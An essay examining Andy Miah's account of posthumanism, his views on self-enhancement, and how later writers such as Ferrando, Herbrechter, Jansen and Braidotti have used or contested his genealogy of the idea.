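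In a 2013 chapter for *The Transhumanist Reader*, Miah concludes that no enhancement is good for everyone. A motorcyclist might want better protection for her head and a chess player a quicker mind. A digestive system that could cope with junk food might appeal to someone who loves it, but would be of no use to people who dislike it. Miah therefore thinks that asking why "we" should enhance ourselves closes the discussion too early. His conclusion is mainly about permission. He holds that people should be free to alter their own bodies and that the state should not impose alterations on them. He explicitly does not extend this freedom to modifying others, for instance by genetically engineering embryos. The talk is harder to reconcile with this position, because the future he welcomes there includes using embryo screening to select against disabilities.

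The history in the 2008 chapter somewhat supports this argument, because if there is no fixed human nature, there is no single template against which to measure improvements. But defending the freedom to alter oneself requires a separate and rather humanist premise about what people may do with their own bodies. Miah's motorcyclist chooses her own form, much like the human being in Pico's oration.

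Another difficulty is that Miah draws on Bourdieu, who used cultural capital to explain how privileged families pass on their advantages. An asset that works by distinguishing its owner also loses value when everyone has it. Miah acknowledges the problem of justice, saying in the talk that no credible system of justice could put raising the upper level of human functioning ahead of basic needs, and that drawing more people into democratic life would be the biggest collective enhancement. He replies that enhancements need not benefit only the rich, citing research in which people on low incomes gain most from a higher IQ. That helps with the functional ground, but does little to justify enhancements whose purpose is to make someone stand out.

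### Are we already posthuman?

In the same talk, Miah proposes that we think of ourselves as "already posthuman". Bostrom writes that it "follows trivially" from his definition that we are not. They use the word differently, so their claims are compatible. Bostrom's posthuman has a capacity that no present human could reach without new technology. Miah's posthuman lives among the tools and techniques through which people continually remake themselves, an idea he takes from the philosopher Jacques Ellul. A man with reading glasses and a smartphone could be posthuman in Miah's sense but is far from it in Bostrom's.

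An argument that moves from one sense to the other will fail. Miah comes close to making one in his review of Hauskeller, where he objects that the journey towards enhancement "has already begun" and mentions coffee, fluoride and laser eye surgery. Critics do have to explain why a stimulant is acceptable in a cup but suspect in a pill. But these examples do not show that a 500-year life or a redesigned mind would be good. And if everyone is already posthuman, becoming posthuman cannot be a reason to take the next drug, so the case for taking it has to rest on what it does.

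## How have later writers used the chapter, and does its history hold up?

Ferrando makes the fullest use of Miah's chapter, in the 2019 book *Philosophical Posthumanism*. The quotation from page 77 appears in a discussion of a difficulty every posthumanist faces. People who try to stop putting humans at the centre are still human, and they write in human languages for other humans. Ferrando thinks they should acknowledge their human standpoint without placing it at the top of a hierarchy of knowledge, and cites Miah as stressing this point.

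Miah's sentence is slightly different because it concerns rank. He denies that humans are a superior species. An astronomer may believe that human science gives the best available account of the universe and still think a whale's life matters as much as her own, while someone who distrusts all human knowledge may believe that God put people in charge of the animals.

Ferrando also changes Miah's question. Miah wants posthumanists to ask what an anthropocentric worldview has omitted, which most obviously means other animals and the rest of nature. Ferrando asks what "the notion of the human" has omitted, and so brings in the women, non-Europeans and queer people whom Western thinkers treated as less than fully human. This assumes that ranking humans above animals is connected to ranking some humans above others. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss gave a reason to think so in a 1979 interview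 that Jansen and colleagues quote. He argued that if people respect one another because of some special human dignity, one group can always decide that it has more of that dignity than the rest.

Ferrando mainly adds that posthumanism also speculates about how the human species might develop. Miah's "need not" leaves room for such speculation, but Ferrando makes it depend on criticism of the old idea of the human. That order makes practical sense, because engineers who try to improve human intelligence without asking whose intelligence has served as the model may just produce more of what their own schools rewarded.

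*On Progress and Reason* cites the other half of Miah's definition, which concerns technology, but only in passing, in an opening sentence that also lists Herbrechter and Ferrando. The article's own argument draws on other thinkers, combining Theodor Adorno's idea of progress with a distinction between instrumental and ethical reason, taken from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, as a remedy for transhumanism. A reader who knew Miah only from this article would take him for a theorist of technology, though the lines on page 77 give little sign that technology is part of his definition.

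*Transcendent Conformity* does more with Miah's ideas, but its mismatched page reference makes it weak evidence of how people have read the published chapter.

Reviewers treated the volume as a book about medicine and ethics. D. Robert MacDougall, in Doody's Review Service in March 2009, described it as a set of essays on altering humanity through medical technology. That June, Peter Herissone-Kelly recommended it in Metapsychology to anyone working on the ethics of enhancement. The passages the publisher quotes from these reviews do not mention Miah. The book's subject may have kept the chapter from reaching literary and cultural theorists, who have written many of the later histories of posthumanism. Jansen and colleagues do not cite it in their 85 notes, and neither does Herbrechter in the 2025 preface *Critical Posthumanism, Now*. Where these writers agree with Miah, they give no sign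 of having taken the point from him, so their agreement is a better test of his history.

### Is there really no beginning?

Jansen and colleagues agree most closely with Miah, finding that there is "not one evident genealogical narrative to reconstruct". They show this by listing where other scholars start the history: Badmington with Marx, Herbrechter with Nietzsche, Ferrando with Heidegger and Wolfe with Foucault.

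Disagreement about where posthumanism began does not prove that it has no starting point. Jansen and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that the origin depends on which kind of posthuman a historian has in mind. A historian interested in the end of "man" as an object of knowledge has good reason to start with Foucault, and one interested in economic forces that shape people without their knowledge can start with Marx. On this account, posthumanism has several beginnings, one for each definition. This claim is more precise than Miah's, and it requires historians to say which definition they are using.

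Herbrechter's *Posthumanism* (2011), which first appeared in German the year after Miah's chapter, offers a reason why the search for an origin keeps failing. It treats the present attack on "human nature" as only the latest phase of a crisis that has always existed within humanism. Miah's history consists of scattered moments, but Herbrechter sees one continuous argument, because humanists never managed to say what the human was. In the 2025 preface, Herbrechter therefore asks posthumanists to look for resistance to humanism inside the various humanisms. Montaigne, a humanist who mocked human pretensions, fits this account but is awkward for Miah's.

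Herbrechter's account, however, gives posthumanism a beginning, because a crisis that has always belonged to humanism can be no older than humanism. Anyone who follows Ferrando in tracing posthumanism back to an Ice Age figurine therefore has to give up Herbrechter's explanation.

Veronica Hollinger's *Historicizing Posthumanism* (2020) covers a shorter history. It starts with the antihumanists of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, who attacked the idea of a fixed and self-contained human subject, and moves on to recent writers who have tried to replace that idea by thinking about the body, people's dependence on the nonhuman world and their entanglement with technology. This shorter span excludes Montaigne and the figurine, but it lets Hollinger treat posthumanism as a debate in which later writers respond to earlier ones.

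Historians can avoid the problem of tracing ideas by tracing words instead. Guesse (2020) chooses this approach in *Fictions and Theories of the Posthuman*, identifying the first uses of "posthuman", "posthumanism" and related terms and following how their meanings changed. But the words' early history is untidy too. Jansen and colleagues mention in a note that, according to Herbrechter, Thomas Blount used "posthumanism" as early as 1656 and the occultist Helena Blavatsky wrote "post-Human" in 1888, 28 years before the example in the Oxford English Dictionary. They set both aside because neither belongs to the post-war fashion for "post-" words. That seems right, since Hassan was not replying to Blount in 1977, but it means that even historians of the word have to decide which uses count.

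Miah's claim covers only philosophical thought, and posthumans may have a longer history in fiction. Guesse recalls Ferrando telling a 2015 conference that they appeared in literature before they appeared in theory or technology. Literary historians disagree about origins much as the philosophers do. Many accounts of the fictional posthuman begin with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Alloun (2025), in *The Posthuman*, calls that genealogy widely accepted but reductive, and looks for earlier, embryonic forms. Alloun relies on literary usage partly to get away from theorists who, in Alloun's view, mostly refer to one another.

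### Crisis, progress and the "post"

Jansen and colleagues distinguish two ways of understanding the "post" in "posthumanism". Some writers think humanism is in crisis, and others think humans are about to improve themselves through technology. The two views are hard to combine because the first group doubts the idea of progress that the second relies on. Page 77 places Miah in the first group, but his phrase "posthuman idea(l)s" allows for both views.

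Herbrechter separates talk about posthumans more firmly from criticism of humanism. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, he classes the belief that humans are turning into posthumans as transhumanism, since "trans-" means going beyond something while "post-" is more ambiguous. This distinction would make Miah's history neater, because Winwood Reade's immortal conquerors of creation would go into a history of transhumanism and the critics of human superiority into a separate one.

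But the line misclassifies some people. Fukuyama wrote a book about posthumans because he wanted governments to prevent them, so not all talk about the posthuman is transhumanism. *A Typology of Posthumanism* handles this better by putting transhumanists and their bioconservative opponents in the same category, "biopolitical posthumanism". Both groups write about posthumans, though they disagree about whether posthumans would be a good thing.

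Herbrechter also concedes that the wish to be more than human is very old. People have always been dissatisfied with a short biological life, and have turned to religion, art and science to get past its limits. In that sense, he says, one might argue that we have always been posthuman. Transhumanist ideals therefore have no obvious beginning either, and Miah was justified in looking for them throughout the history of philosophy, though he may have been wrong to group them with their critics.

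Guesse would probably not call it a mistake. Guesse argues that the posthuman is a single figure that is at once a character in fiction, an object of scientific speculation and a philosophical concept. If so, nobody can use the word for a philosophical criticism without also making readers think of cyborgs. This describes well how readers react to the word, but a philosopher can still say which meaning an argument depends on, and Herbrechter's distinction is useful for that. In *Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2024) recalls an earlier definition of posthumanism as the "malaise or euphoria" people feel when they take the end of anthropocentrism seriously.

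A more awkward question for Miah is why he needs "post" at all if it need not mean "later". Jansen and colleagues borrow the term "posterizing impulse" from the philosopher Paul Taylor, who was writing about claims that society has become "postracial". Writers who give in to this impulse announce a historic break to distance themselves from an older way of doing things. Jansen and colleagues think Hassan mostly resisted it, and Miah also resists it on page 77. Jansen and colleagues still doubt that the prefix helps, and they prefer Haraway's joke that people are "compost", part of the soil they share with other species.

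Miah could answer that his "post" marks a disagreement with people who still believe in human superiority, but "anti-" would express that disagreement more plainly. Herbrechter makes the best case for "post-", arguing that posthumanists cannot simply oppose humanism because they still depend on it. In the 2025 preface, he wants to keep the humanist practice of careful reading because people need it to see through misleading language in politics and science.

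### Who can afford to leave humanism?

Jansen and colleagues object on political more than historical grounds. Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of decolonisation, saw that European humanism had been defined against black people, but instead of abandoning the human, he wanted a new humanity, which colonised people would create by freeing themselves. The philosopher Lewis Gordon argued more sharply in the 1990s that only a dominant group is in a position to give up on humanism, because its own humanity was never in doubt. Zakiyyah Iman Jackson adds that posthumanists have largely ignored black writers' criticisms of "man" and stayed within a Western idea of reason.

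This objection affects Miah's premise less than it first appears. People can insist that they are fully human without claiming to rank above other animals, and Lévi-Strauss's argument suggests that giving up the claim to superiority would make their claim to humanity more secure. But the objection does affect the history, because if posthumanism is a reading of the history of philosophy, it matters whose philosophy people read. A historian who follows Miah's advice to look for omissions would have to include Fanon, who criticized humanism in an attempt to take it over. Ferrando calls for several "global genealogies" to avoid a "culturally biased foundational myth". This gives a second reason for not naming a beginning, since the one chosen would very likely be European.

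### Why did posthumanism spread when it did?

If people have appealed to posthuman ideas throughout the history of philosophy, that alone cannot explain why so many scholars took them up after 1990. Miah attributes this to emerging technology. Jansen and colleagues later added other causes: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008, rising inequality and populism, and a growing awareness of environmental damage from about 2015. The environmental explanation is the most convincing because it gives people a specific reason to doubt human mastery of nature, whereas a financial crisis could just as easily have revived Marxism.

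Herbrechter points to changes in the universities. As the humanities lost money, students and prestige, scholars moved into new subjects and formed alliances with the sciences, so they stood to benefit from a theory that spanned the humanities and the sciences. This helps explain why posthumanism flourished in literature departments while doctors, as Miah found in Barcelona, were sceptical, though it doesn't make the theory false.

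Herbrechter also suggests that posthumanism has gone through phases. Writers first concentrated on cyborgs, prostheses and the enhancement of the body, then on digital technology and artificial intelligence, and most recently on ecology and the ties between humans and other living things. Miah's chapter belongs to the first phase by its setting, a volume on medical enhancement. But his attack on the ranking of species on page 77 would fit into the third, which may be why Ferrando could still use it eleven years later. Herbrechter even proposes imagining a posthumanism without technology. Miah's argument on page 77 would still fit such a posthumanism, but his fuller definition would not, because it includes the effort to rethink the human in light of new technologies.

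Miah's comparison with postmodernism has held up fairly well. He expected posthumanism to divide scholars, and in 2025 Herbrechter reported that they had not agreed on whether it was progressive or regressive, whether it broke with modernity or followed logically from it, or even whether it described anything real. But posthumanism has become an established approach across much of the humanities and social sciences, and a two-volume handbook on it was published in 2022.

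The split with transhumanism now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. In *Posthuman Ethics for AI*, Braidotti (2025) accuses transhumanists in the technology industry of dreaming about the distant future and other planets while neglecting environmental damage and inequality on Earth. She objects especially to talk of a single "humanity" that AI will either enhance or threaten, because it hides who benefits and who faces biased algorithms at a border. She says she is "all in favour of posthuman transformation", provided that governments regulate it and marginalised groups help to shape it. She does not mention Miah, although, like him, she rejects human exceptionalism and welcomes some ways of changing the human. Her essay quotes no AI developers, so it is better evidence of what posthumanists object to than of what the industry believes. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) draws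 on it for a different purpose, a theory of moral standing based on relationships between people and AI systems.
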